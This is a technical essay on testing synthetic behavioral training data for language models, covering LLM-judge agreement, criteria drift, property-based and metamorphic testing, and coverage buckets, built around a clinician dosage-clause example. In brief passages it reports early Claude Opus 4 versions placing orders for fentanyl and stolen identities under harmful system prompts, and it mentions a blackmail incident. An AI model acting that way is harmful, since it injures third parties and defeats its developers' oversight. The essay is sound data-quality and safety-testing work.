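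Recovering criteria from choices is hard in practice. In the study of research reports, a model trained on the experts' preferences wrote grading rubrics that predicted 65.7% of held-out choices. Random guessing would get 50%, and two experts agreed with each other on 71.4%.

The comparison with the specification is essential. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes earlier evidence that oracles written by language models tend to capture what a program does instead of what it was meant to do. Principles drawn from faulty data have the same weakness, so the faulty data would pass any check based on them. A model's internal response to the data is evidence more of how training on the data affects the model than of whether the data meets the specification.

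### Measuring agreement

Developers often justify an LLM judge by its agreement with people or with other judges. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two judges that each flag 2% of records at random would agree on about 96% of all records, nearly always because both passed the record.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p_o be the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label:

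κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters.

In the stress test, for example, o3 flagged 35.5% of responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. By chance they would agree on about 54% of responses (0.355 × 0.365 + 0.645 × 0.635). They actually agreed on 76.8%, so kappa is about 0.50.

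Kappa also has a problem with rare labels, because it can be near zero even when annotators almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.75% of their judgments on one question, but the agreement expected by chance from their label frequencies was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. They agreed on the common label, but this doesn't show that they could agree on the rare one.

The imaginary judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity shows the same effect. Its kappa against the truth is 0.36 on the dosage data, where 2% of records are violations, but would be 0.75 on a test set with equal numbers of violations and conforming records. A high kappa on a balanced test set is therefore little help in predicting how many false alarms to expect on a real dataset, and a judge with a low kappa on skewed data is not necessarily bad. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful to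 report.

### How far judges agree about compliance

Published results on agreement between LLM judges and humans range from no better than chance to very high. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked three crowd workers and three LLM judges whether 60 responses complied with statements in OpenAI's specification. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) compared an LLM evaluator with human experts on 24,720 judgments, using about 20 specifications for each response.

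| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three LLM judges, 5,000 responses | 68% to 77% pairwise agreement; Fleiss' kappa 0.42 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | People and LLM judges, 60 responses | Kappa −0.09 to 0.34 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Pairs of people, the same 60 responses | Kappa −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *From Preference Data to Personalization* | LLM grader and human majority, 299 items | Kappa 0.84 |
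| *Reasoning over Boundaries* | LLM evaluator and human experts, 24,720 judgments | Kappa 0.86 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the judges because the test items differed. The stress test deliberately used requests in which two values conflict, so it measured agreement on hard cases. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the human majority found a fault in 44% of items, and such a nearly even split makes high kappas easier to reach.

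Ahmed and colleagues say their values are low because most responses complied. They emphasize that, on average, people agreed with the LLM judges at least as well as with one another. That is reasonable, but with 60 responses and few violations, the comparison can't show that the judges are good at finding violations.

To test the effect of changing judges, Rhodes and Singer used a Claude judge to score several models' compliance, then rescored stored responses with judges from Google and OpenAI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Google judge's scores were 0.037 higher on average than the Claude judge's, and the OpenAI judge's were 0.098 lower. For one model, the judges' highest and lowest scores differed by 0.216. The order of the models barely changed, and each new judge reversed only one pair, whose scores were 0.02 apart.

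For a data pipeline, this suggests that comparing two versions of a dataset with the same judge is safer than claiming that either is 98% compliant. It also suggests caution with filters that use a fixed threshold, such as 9 out of 10, because a different judge might keep a very different number of records. If two versions of a pipeline differ by only a point or two, even their ranking could depend on the judge.

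### Judge error, ambiguity and bad wording

When judges disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the specification may allow both readings. Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements in the stress test and concluded that most came from different interpretations. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The o3 judge passed the response because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established theories made it less factual. OpenAI's specification did not make clear whether an omission can violate a rule about accuracy.

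The dosage clause can produce both kinds of disagreement. If a judge passes a response that gives full clinical detail to a self-described nurse on a pharmacy site, the judge is wrong, because the clause explicitly rules this out. If the operator has written only "You assist staff at St Mary's Hospital", careful readers could disagree about whether that identifies the users as clinicians, since hospital staff include receptionists.

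A developer can distinguish a mistaken judge from an ambiguous clause by giving disputed records to several people who have not seen the judges' verdicts. If the people agree with one another but not with the judge, the judge is probably wrong. If they also split, and cite different words in the clause to defend their answers, the clause is probably ambiguous. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that its LLM grader disagreed with the human majority mostly on items where the people also disagreed with one another.

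The next step is to add a clarifying sentence, such as "A workplace alone does not identify users as clinicians", and judge the same records again. Disagreement caused by ambiguity should shrink, but a judge that failed to apply the original rule may well fail to apply the new sentence too. Another way to test for judge error is to reword irrelevant parts of a record, which metamorphic testing does systematically.

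Ambiguity also limits error calculations based on sensitivity and specificity, which assume that each record has a true label. An ambiguous record has none until someone decides what the clause means. If 1,500 of the 50,000 records are ambiguous, the violation rate can vary by up to three percentage points depending on the reading, however accurate the judge is. It's better to report those records separately than to count them as passes or violations.

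Bad wording is harder to detect because it can produce perfect agreement among judges. Under one statement in OpenAI's specification, the assistant was supposed to help prevent imminent harm but also give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Ahmed and colleagues tested it with a scenario in which a user waiting for an ambulance beside a pool, with a friend lying unconscious, asked for detailed CPR steps. Three models gave the steps, and every judge marked all three responses as violations. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording, but also think the judges followed it too literally. A search for disagreement would have missed this case, so a person had to read the unanimous verdicts to find the problem.

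### Criteria that change during grading

The oracles discussed so far apply a fixed specification, but a specification can change while people grade outputs. In the EvalGen study, participants graded outputs as good or bad while the tool looked for automatic checks that matched their grades. Their criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing criteria. For instance, two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this only of most entities. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said of another criterion. Shankar and colleagues concluded that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging outputs.

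If that is right, no specification written in advance can be a complete oracle. But the evidence is limited to nine participants, who worked in sessions of about an hour, mostly on a task the researchers supplied. They started with a prompt and had no specification that anyone had spent months revising. Some drift is unsurprising under those conditions.

Adding a missing criterion is ordinary requirements work, since software teams also discover what they want by looking at early versions. A reviewer who reads the hospital prompt and asks for a definition of "clinician" has improved the dosage clause, and the old wording still helped find the problem.

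Relaxing a criterion to fit the outputs is more worrying. A reviewer who reads 50 fluent answers that trust self-described nurses might start to find the practice reasonable. The standard would then come from the data it is supposed to test. Sometimes the reviewer will be right that the original rule is too strict, so such changes shouldn't be banned. But the reason for a change should make sense to someone who hasn't seen how often the model breaks the rule. For example, the people who wrote the clause can debate whether nurses need this information in emergencies, but knowing that most of the answers break the rule gives them no argument to debate.

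Later work uses both revision and fixed criteria. Zhang and colleagues recommend using disagreement between judges to identify which principles need clearer definitions or more examples. By contrast, Rhodes and Singer chose their extraction settings for each document before looking at any output, so that the results could not influence the choice. *Narrow Decision Models* goes further, with an evaluation plan in which researchers fix the metrics and decision rules first and open the held-out data only once.

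Reviewers can first grade a sample and revise the clause as they go, recording each change and its reason. They then freeze the clause, regrade the earlier records under the final version and measure the judge's error rates on a fresh sample. Error rates measured under the old wording no longer apply, because some of the labels behind them may have changed. If the fresh sample leads to another substantive revision, the developer has to repeat the measurement.

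Writing a specification in advance therefore still makes sense despite criteria drift, but its first draft should not serve as the final oracle.

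## Property-based testing and coverage of the specification

An oracle can check only the cases it is given. A developer writing test cases for the dosage clause by hand will think of the nurse, perhaps a doctor, and then start to run out of ideas. In property-based testing, the developer instead states a property that should hold for every case, and a program generates the cases.

### How QuickCheck works

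*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presented property-based testing as a library of about 300 lines for the programming language Haskell. The tester supplies a property, which is a function that returns true or false for a given input, and a generator, which produces random inputs. QuickCheck tries 100 inputs by default. If the property is false for one of them, QuickCheck stops and prints that input as a counterexample.

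One of their examples tests list reversal. Reversing two joined lists should give the second list reversed, followed by the first list reversed. If the tester accidentally writes the property with the reversed lists in the wrong order, QuickCheck might report [2] and [-2, 1] as a counterexample. Joining and reversing these lists gives [1, -2, 2], but the faulty property requires [2, 1, -2].

The error here was in the property rather than the program, which is common. Claessen and Hughes found that their errors divided roughly evenly among generators, specifications and programs. They thought the specification errors were worth finding too, because each one revealed a misunderstanding of the code.

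Property-based testing lets a tester check a list-reversing function without working out the reverse of any particular list. This makes it attractive for testing answers about paracetamol, where a tester can require a caution without choosing its wording.

Passing 100 tests can mean very little if most of them are easy. Claessen and Hughes used QuickCheck to test that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves it sorted. QuickCheck generates random lists and discards the unsorted ones, which favors short lists because they are more likely to be sorted by chance. In one run, 81 of the 100 remaining lists had at most one element, and a badly broken insertion function could pass on all of those. In a larger project, every property passed while more than 95% of the tests exercised the same easy case. Claessen and Hughes fixed this by writing a generator that favored harder cases, which reduced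 the easy ones to between 20% and 25% of the tests.

A generator for the dosage clause could have the same problem. If a model invents random questions about medicines, most users will not mention a profession and most operators will not describe their users. A hundred passing tests would then provide almost no evidence about the exception. It's better for the generator to choose these two facts first, as in a pipeline that fixes its labels in advance.

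Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, have a useful pattern for aiming at a boundary. They start from a failure and have a model write four kinds of variant around it. In one case, a question-answering program returned "Michael J. Fox" when the expected answer was his full name, Michael Andrew Fox. The boundary variant kept the same clues but asked for his professional name, so that the old answer became correct. Applied to the nurse on the pharmacy site, the four kinds might look like this:

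| Variant | Case for the dosage clause | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: the same rule in a new situation | A user says he is a paramedic, and the operator says nothing about users | Standard range, plus what would change it |
| Negative: a situation where the rule does not apply | A hospital's system prompt identifies the users as clinicians, and one asks about insulin | Full clinical detail, no caution |
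| Boundary: one decisive change | The nurse's original message, with a sentence added to the system prompt that identifies the users as clinicians | Full clinical detail, no caution |
| Stress: added distractions | The nurse's original message, plus her staff number and a long account of her shift | Standard range, plus what would change it |

Yuan and Qian used their variants to improve prompts and training data, not to test a dataset, so their results don't show how many faults such a generator would find.

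### How many faults property-based tests find

The best evidence comes from ordinary software. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, studied 426 programs that use Hypothesis, the most popular Python library for property-based testing. They defined 12 categories of these tests and wrote a tool to sort tests into them. They also ran the test suites of 40 projects against mutants of the projects' code.

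The average property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which usually checks a case chosen by hand. Tests that looked for exceptions, checked types or checked that a collection included an item were over 19 times as effective as other property-based tests.

The totals look quite different. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026), the two kinds of test together caught 1,610 mutants in that study. Unit tests caught 1,365 and property-based tests caught 467, with some caught by both. Unit tests caught more in 32 of the 40 projects. Both comparisons can be true because projects have far more unit tests. The figures imply that property-based tests caught 245 mutants that every unit test missed, so they are a useful addition to hand-written cases but a poor replacement for them.

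How much property-based tests add depends on the existing tests. *Teralizer* (2025), which describes a tool for turning unit tests into property-based ones, gives an example. A unit test that checks only that the absolute value of 0 is 0 will miss a fault that gives positive numbers the wrong sign, but a property tested on many numbers will find it. *Teralizer* (2026), a second paper on the tool, reports that the conversion raised the mutation score of automatically generated tests by 1.22 to 3.93 percentage points on one benchmark. For developer-written tests that already caught about 80% of mutants, the gain was at most 0.07 points. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) found that generated properties scored 8.6 points higher than a standard test generator on one benchmark and 2.3 points lower on another.

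Canedo's own results were even worse. He wrote 12 suites of properties for an air traffic control simulator. Across four modules and 366 mutants, they caught only 3 that the hand-written tests had missed.

Part of the explanation is that one test computed its expected result with the code it was testing, a mistake that is easy to repeat with behavioral data. The test checked the width of the racetrack flown by an aircraft waiting to land. It calculated the expected width using the simulator's own turn-radius function and the aircraft's actual speed. When a mutant lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, the racetrack and the expected width both shrank by 24%, so the test passed. After Canedo based the expected width on the published procedure instead, the suite caught 8 more of that module's 46 mutants. Other mutants survived in functions that the tests never called, and all the evidence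 comes from one system with one author.

For the dosage clause, the equivalent mistake would be a check that gets each record's expected response from the pipeline. If someone swaps two rows in the pipeline's lookup table, the data and the expected responses change together and every check passes. The same thing happens if the judge receives the pipeline's extracted principle ("Give clinicians full clinical detail") instead of the clause. The expected responses need to come from a separate version of the four-row table, written directly from the clause.

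### Properties for pipeline code

Testers have to build the rest of a property-based test suite for the dosage data by analogy, because no published pipeline appears to have one. The easiest place to start is the code that prepares records for training. It has exact oracles and needs no language model, so a tester can run thousands of random conversations through it. The generator should produce awkward conversations, with missing system prompts, empty replies, many turns and text in several scripts.

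```
for 1,000 random conversations c:
    tokens, mask = prepare(c)
    assert parse(tokens) == c
    assert text_selected_by(mask) ==
           every assistant reply in c, each with its end token
```

The first assertion checks a round trip. A parser should be able to recover the original conversation from the text produced by the chat template, which inserts the markers between speakers. If a user types something that looks like the marker for a system prompt, a poorly written template could turn the rest of that message into an instruction from the operator. Because the dosage clause depends entirely on who said what, this bug would add a false permission to the record even though the wording stays the same.

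The second assertion would catch a mask that lets the model train on user text. It would also catch the fault that Wen and colleagues found at Amazon, where the mask left out the token that ends a reply.

Deduplication code removes records that are nearly identical. A standard property to test is that running it twice gives the same result as running it once. For behavioral data, it is more important that the code never treats two records as duplicates if the specification requires different responses. Two dosage records can share a 300-word system prompt and the same question, and differ only in the sentence "The users are clinicians." A 95% similarity threshold could delete one of them, and would tend to break up the closely matched pairs that best teach a model where the required response changes.

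Code that splits data into training and test sets should put each record in exactly one set and keep all records from the same scenario together. The second condition matters because pipelines often generate several prompts from one scenario. If those prompts are divided between the two sets, the model's test score will partly reflect memorization of near-copies.

### Properties for single examples

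At the level of single records, the dosage clause becomes a short program. Here `judge` stands for an LLM judge answering a narrow question, with the errors that such judges make:

```
for each record r:
    full    = judge(r, "gives full clinical detail?")
    range   = judge(r, "gives the standard range?")
    caution = judge(r, "lists what would change the dose?")
    if operator_identifies_clinicians(r):
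        assert full and not caution
    else:
        assert range and caution and not full
```

This code does not refer to the user's claim to be a clinician. The claim makes no difference under the clause, so a check that referred to it would probably be wrong.

Both branches are necessary because, as Canedo points out, code that does too little can satisfy a safety property as easily as correct code can. For example, a dataset in which the assistant refuses every question satisfies the property "no unverified user gets full clinical detail." Only a test of the other branch, which requires full detail for identified clinicians, would show that the dataset is useless.

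Running this program over a finished dataset is ordinary data validation, because nothing generates new inputs. In property-based testing, the tester runs the pipeline itself on random scenarios and uses the program to look for one that produces a bad record. This costs more, since every test case needs several model calls, but it can reveal a fault in a prompt template before the developer has paid for 50,000 records.

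Someone also has to think of the properties. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had a language model do this for 100 Python packages. Their agent reads a module and its documentation, infers properties, runs the tests and reviews any failures before reporting a bug. A model could propose properties for a behavioral specification in much the same way. It should be given only the specification, not the data.

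### Properties for the whole dataset

Some faults are invisible in any single record. Checks for these take the final training file as their input, after every filter has run:

```
for each source in the manifest:
    assert count(records from source) >= minimum[source]
for each of the four cases:
    assert 0.15 <= share(case) <= 0.35
assert share(refusals) <= 0.02
for each common phrase not on the allowed list:
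    assert |rate(caution, with phrase) -
            rate(caution, without phrase)| <= 0.10
```

The manifest lists every source that should contribute records. The numerical bounds are judgment calls. Equal shares for the four cases may not even be best, since the model learns the clause mostly from the two cases where operator and user differ. But a developer who writes down a bound will at least notice when a filter cuts a case from 25% of the data to 3%.

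The last check looks for wording that a model could use as a shortcut to predict the response. It needs a list of allowed phrases because some phrases should predict the response. For example, when a prompt says "The users are clinicians", the response should leave out the caution. A word like "ward" is harder to classify because it may realistically appear mostly in prompts for clinicians, but a model could still use it as a shortcut.

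The check should also exclude rare phrases. If half of all responses include the caution, the caution's rate among 20 records that contain a given phrase has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a check of thousands of phrases would produce many false positives. With 400 records, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

### Two real faults

UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which a language model rates and critiques other models' responses. Developers turn the ratings into preference pairs. Argilla, a company that makes tools for reviewing data, sorted the preferred responses by rating and read some of the highest-rated ones. Many were poor and had highly negative written critiques, but their overall rating was 10, the highest possible. Argilla found hundreds of such cases and later traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. The same mismatch appeared in the data for Zephyr,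 a chat model from Hugging Face.

The pattern suggests that a bug turned very low scores into very high ones. Such a bug can make the worst response in a preference pair the "chosen" one.

A simple property would have exposed the fault: a response with a top rating must not have a damning critique. Checking this requires a language model or a basic sentiment classifier, and with hundreds of bad examples, even a mediocre classifier would have found some. Code that compared the overall rating with the dataset's separate ratings for different qualities may also have caught the fault, without analyzing any text. Argilla used those separate ratings to build a replacement set of pairs.

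The second fault was a missing dataset. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes early versions of the model that would follow clearly harmful instructions in a system prompt. When told to act as a dark web shopping assistant, for instance, they would place orders for fentanyl and stolen identity information. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only finetuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts.

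Anthropic did not think the omission was the only cause, and fixing the behavior took several kinds of changes to its alignment finetuning. Fortune (2025) reported that restoring the dataset had largely solved the problem, a stronger claim than the one in the system card.

The manifest check above would have caught the omission before training started. Given Anthropic's view of the causes, this might not have prevented the behavior, but it would have saved the time it took to discover the omission through a trained model's behavior, and investigators could have moved straight on to the other causes.

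A manifest doesn't detect a file that is present but nearly empty, or a filter that later removes most of the file's records. To catch these problems, the developer needs a property about content, such as a minimum number of records with harmful system prompts. Both properties are obvious in hindsight, but it is harder to write them beforehand, along with checks for everything else that could go missing. A systematic list of cases helps the developer do this.

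### Shrinking a failing conversation

A random test often fails on an input that is too complicated to understand. The original QuickCheck only printed the counterexample. Claessen and Hughes report that one user, Andy Gill, added a function that lists smaller versions of a failing input. His version of the tool tries these in turn to find one that also fails, a technique testers now call shrinking.

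Suppose that a random scenario for the dosage clause has a long system prompt and four exchanges, and that the pipeline's final response wrongly gives a self-described nurse full clinical detail. The shrinker removes one piece at a time, runs the pipeline again and checks the new response:

| Piece removed | Does the new response still break the clause? | What the shrinker does |
|---|---|---|
| The first three exchanges, about opening hours | Yes | Leaves them out |
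| Instructions about tone in the system prompt | Yes | Leaves them out |
| The user's claim to be a nurse | No | Puts it back |
| The user's account of a long shift | Yes | Leaves it out |

The reduced test case contains only a one-line system prompt for a pharmacy and the message "I'm a nurse. What's the maximum dose of paracetamol?" A developer can see at once that the claim to be a nurse triggers the failure and can start looking for the instruction that caused it.

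Conversations are harder to shrink than lists because language model outputs are random. If a scenario fails in 60% of runs, a smaller version that passes once may have passed by chance. Five runs are enough to check, since a version that still fails 60% of the time has about a 1% chance of passing all five. For a scenario that fails in 20% of runs, it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Testing the removal of each of a dozen pieces once would then take 168 runs of the pipeline.

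Removing text can also change the correct answer. If the shrinker deletes a hospital's statement that its users are clinicians, giving full clinical detail becomes a violation, and the tool may report this unrelated failure as a simpler version of the original. The tester must therefore work out the required response again after every cut. This is easy with the structured scenarios described above, because the shrinker can change the underlying facts and look up the new answer.

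A tester can also shrink a finished record while leaving the response unchanged. This can explain a strange verdict from a judge, though it gives no information about the pipeline. If the judge still flags a record after everything except one harmless sentence has been removed, the fault is probably in the judge.

### What a clean sample can show

Random testing also gives a way to bound the rate of faults that remain. If a share p of all records break the clause, the chance that n randomly chosen records contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

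p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After checking 300 records without finding a violation, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. QuickCheck's default of 100 tests, if all pass, gives a bound of about 3%. To bound the rate at 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 passing checks.

The required sample is a little smaller for a finished dataset, because each record drawn leaves fewer unchecked. If 50,000 records contain five violations, a random sample of about 22,500 has a 95% chance of including at least one. That is still far more than people will read. If code can check the property, it can run on every record, so sampling is unnecessary. The bound matters mainly for human review and for testing a pipeline that can produce unlimited new records.

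The bound on the violation rate relies on a random sample and an accurate check. The first 300 records in a file may not be representative, since they could all come from a few scenarios. If the judge catches only 80% of violations, the bound after 300 passes rises only slightly, from 1% to 1.25%. False alarms are more of a nuisance, because a judge that wrongly flags 5% of good records will flag about 15 of the 300, and someone has to read all 15 before calling the sample clean.

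Like the estimates of judge error, the bound applies only to the dataset as a whole. Suppose 2% of the records involve unverified clinicians. A sample of 300 will contain about six of these records, and if all six are clean, they show only that the violation rate in that group is below about 39%. To get the 1% bound for each of the four cases, a developer needs 300 records from each.

Ravi and Coblenz found that 76% of the mutants that property-based tests caught were caught within the first 20 random inputs. A few dozen tests can still miss rare faults. A fault that appears within 20 inputs affects many inputs, and the study could not count faults so rare that no test found them. The first 20 inputs would probably miss a template error that appears only when a nurse writes in Spanish.

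### Dimensions, buckets and pairs

Claessen and Hughes considered the lack of any coverage measurement to be QuickCheck's major limitation, because a tester has to decide alone whether the random inputs were varied enough. For behavioral data, the usual remedy would be to list the dimensions along which cases can differ and count the records for each combination, or bucket. The dosage clause might have these:

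| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| What the operator says about users | Nothing; general public; clinicians; only a workplace |
| What the user claims to be | Nothing; nurse; doctor; patient |
| Medicine | Paracetamol; ibuprofen; insulin; warfarin |
| Request | Maximum dose; a child's dose; a missed dose; a possible overdose |
| Setting | Single question; long conversation; document to edit; access to patient records |

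Five dimensions with four values each give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. With 300 clean records per combination, the dataset would need more than 300,000 records for a single clause.

Combinatorial testing reduces this number by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Any two dimensions have 16 pairs of values, so at least 16 cases are needed. Sixteen are also enough for this table, because the 10 ways to choose two dimensions give 160 pairs in total, each case covers 10 pairs, and the cases can be arranged so that no pair appears twice.

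Testing only 16 cases relies on the assumption that most faults depend on one or two values. A fault that depends on what the operator says and what the user claims will show up, because all 16 of those pairs are present. A fault that also requires access to patient records might not, because the 16 cases include only a quarter of the 64 combinations of values for three dimensions. Covering every combination of three values takes 64 cases, still far fewer than 1,024.

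Sixteen cases may be enough to test a pipeline, but they are too few to train on. Each case is better treated as a category that needs many records with different wording and circumstances.

Claessen and Hughes cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s that compared random testing with dividing the inputs into groups and testing each group. The second method was only slightly better, and running 20% more random tests would remove the advantage. Random testing may therefore be enough for small programs, where random inputs reach most of the code anyway. The argument for it is weaker when an important case is rare. If 1 in 1,000 random scenarios has an unverified nurse, a run of 120 has only about an 11% chance of including one. Another reason for a training set to cover each case is that the model has to learn from it.

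### Coverage-driven verification

Developers of autonomous vehicles already sort test scenarios into buckets. In coverage-driven verification, they choose dimensions such as weather, road type and the behavior of other drivers, treat each combination of values as a bucket, and generate random scenarios within it. They record how often they have tested each bucket and how often the vehicle failed there. They then add scenarios to buckets with few tests, and add new dimensions when they find unexpected failures.

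A 2026 proposal would apply this method to alignment training. Its dimensions include the type of temptation and the AI's role, and it suggests crossing two dimensions at a time while randomizing the others. In an invented example, an AI that runs a company and is tempted by profit fails 0.5% of tests, but only 23% of the tests planned for that combination have been run. A table showing both figures helps a developer see that the low failure rate is based on incomplete testing.

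The proposal argues by analogy, reports no experiments, and acknowledges large gaps. Nobody knows the right dimensions in advance, and tasks that last months may have a huge number of them. The method also suits accidents better than attacks, because an average failure rate means little when an adversary can keep choosing the one bucket that fails. The dosage clause involves both. Real nurses will turn up more or less at random, but people who want the restricted detail will try different claims until one works.

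The choice of dimensions is probably the weakest point. A "setting" dimension would have shown that Claude's safety training lacked agentic data, but only if someone had included it before the blackmail made the gap obvious.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

DeepXplore, a tool for testing neural networks, introduced neuron coverage in 2017. This metric is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates above some threshold. It was modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run, on the idea that inactive neurons, like unexecuted lines, might hide faults. But later studies found that inputs chosen to raise neuron coverage did not reliably reveal more faults. Activating a neuron is much weaker evidence that behavior has been tested than running a line of code, because a single neuron doesn't usually correspond to one piece of behavior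 that could be right or wrong.

Code coverage can mislead even for ordinary programs. *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, uses planted faults rather than code coverage as its measure because higher coverage does not always mean finding more bugs. One reason, according to *Teralizer* (2025), is that coverage is the same whether a test tries one input or hundreds that follow the same path through the code.

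Buckets based on a specification are better justified than neurons, since each one corresponds to something the developer cares about. They can mislead in the same way, though, because a bucket with 500 records counts as full even if all of them are paraphrases of one conversation.

*BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing coverage in synthetic training data. Huang and colleagues train models to use tools, such as programs that look up a booking. They observed that the many different scenarios other pipelines invent for variety can exercise the same behavior. For example, finding a passenger's ID before looking up a flight is much like finding a customer's ID before looking up an order.

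One pipeline starts from a list of 100 behaviors, made by merging a language model's descriptions of the behaviors in public examples of tool use. It picks a combination of behaviors and writes a task that should require them. A language model then checks whether the reference solution contains every chosen behavior, and if one is missing, the pipeline revises the task. The pipeline later applies the same check to each transcript of a model attempting the task, and keeps only transcripts that contain all the chosen behaviors and solve the task.

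The resulting data covered all 100 behaviors, against 26 for an earlier pipeline built around scenarios. This comparison is a little unfair because the list was BehaviorPilot's own target. The training results are more informative:

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 30.0 |
| 4,000 tasks in 100 environments, no behavior targets | 42.4 | 22.6 |
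| 16,000 tasks in 400 environments, no behavior targets | 45.6 | 24.3 |
| 4,000 tasks in 100 environments, with behavior targets | 48.5 | 44.8 |

Both columns show average success rates, in percent, on public tests of tool use. Training on the targeted data gave better results than training on four times as much untargeted data, which made the model worse on τ²-Bench. In the part of BFCL where requests lacked necessary information, the untrained model succeeded 35.0% of the time. The untargeted data lowered this to between 27% and 29%, while the targeted data raised it to 44.0%. One possible reason is that few of the untargeted tasks required the model to notice missing information.

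This is good evidence that targeting behaviors helps, but weaker evidence for any particular coverage number. Huang and colleagues found that more examples of a behavior did not guarantee better performance. Checks before a risky action were the main behavior in 3.38% of their transcripts, compared with 7.48% of the earlier pipeline's. Yet their model succeeded on 50.8% of the τ²-Bench tasks involving such checks, while the model trained on the earlier pipeline's transcripts succeeded on 29.5%.

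They also compared ways of adding about 6,000 tasks to the 4,000 targeted ones over three rounds. When they divided the new tasks equally among the 100 behaviors, the BFCL score fell slightly, from 48.5 to 47.5, while the τ²-Bench score rose from 44.8 to 48.9. When they gave more tasks to the behaviors on which the current model failed most often, the scores rose to 52.3 on BFCL and 50.7 on τ²-Bench. The second allocation therefore made better use of the extra data, but finding it required training and testing a model after each round.

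## Metamorphic testing of data generators and judges

The four-row table gives the required response to any dosing question, but few clauses determine the response so exactly. If a specification asks the assistant to be frank but kind about a user's novel, nobody can write the correct reply in advance. A tester may still know how two replies should compare. For example, the criticism should be just as frank if the user signs her message Maria instead of Anna. Metamorphic testing checks whether expected relations like this one hold between outputs.

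### How a relation replaces the right answer

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, introduced the method for ordinary programs. They started from tests that a program had passed, which testers usually set aside, and derived new tests from them. One of their examples is a faulty program for solving linear equations, which received these three:

x + 2y + 3z = 1
2x + 2y + 3z = 1
3x + 3y + 3z = 1

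The program first gave the correct solution, x = 0, y = 0, z = 1/3. Swapping the second and third equations can't change the solution, but after the swap the program reported no solution. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have revealed the fault, because that answer was right.

Metamorphic testing is most useful when nobody can check the answer. In a large road network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest one. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If a program gives two different distances, the tester can tell it has a fault without knowing the true distance.

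Formally, let f be the system under test. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs:

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

The tester changes a source input to make one or more follow-up inputs. In the road example, R_i is "x₂ is the same journey as x₁ in reverse", and R_o is "the two distances are equal". If R_i holds and R_o does not, at least one output is wrong, though the test does not show which.

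This conclusion is valid only if every correct system would satisfy the relation, a condition that Zheng and colleagues include in their definition. In mathematics, a tester can often prove that a relation meets this condition. Elsewhere, according to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), people guess relations, mine them from data or crowd-source them, so the relations may be wrong. A behavioral specification falls in between, because its clauses imply relations but someone has to read the clauses correctly.

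### Three kinds of test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought these ideas into language processing with a tool called CheckList. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction.

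Only the last two are metamorphic. The first is closer to an ordinary unit test.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied all three categories of test to commercial systems that rate text as positive or negative. Google's system failed 54.2% of minimum functionality tests with sentences like "The food is not poor." Its rating changed in 20.8% of cases when the researchers replaced one place name with another. When they added an insult such as "You are lame" to tweets addressed to airlines, its rating became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. These systems date from 2019, so the results don't describe current models, but testers still use the three categories.

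### Relations for the dosage clause

The following relations for the dosage clause are constructions by analogy. The first three start from a pharmacy's system prompt that gives no information about users, and a user who asks about a dose without mentioning a profession:

1. Rephrase the question. The caution should stay.
2. Add the user's claim to be a nurse. The caution should stay.
3. Add "The users are clinicians" to the system prompt. The caution should disappear.
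4. Move that sentence from the system prompt into the user's message. The caution should return.

Suppose that the responses in a dataset actually follow one of the rules below. The table shows which relations would hold:

| Rule behind the responses | 1. Rephrase | 2. Add user's claim | 3. Add operator's line | 4. Move the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dosage clause | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
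| Always give the caution | Holds | Holds | Breaks | Breaks |
| Never give the caution | Holds | Holds | Breaks | Breaks |
| Believe anyone who mentions clinicians | Holds | Breaks | Holds | Breaks |
| The clause in reverse | Holds | Holds | Breaks | Breaks |

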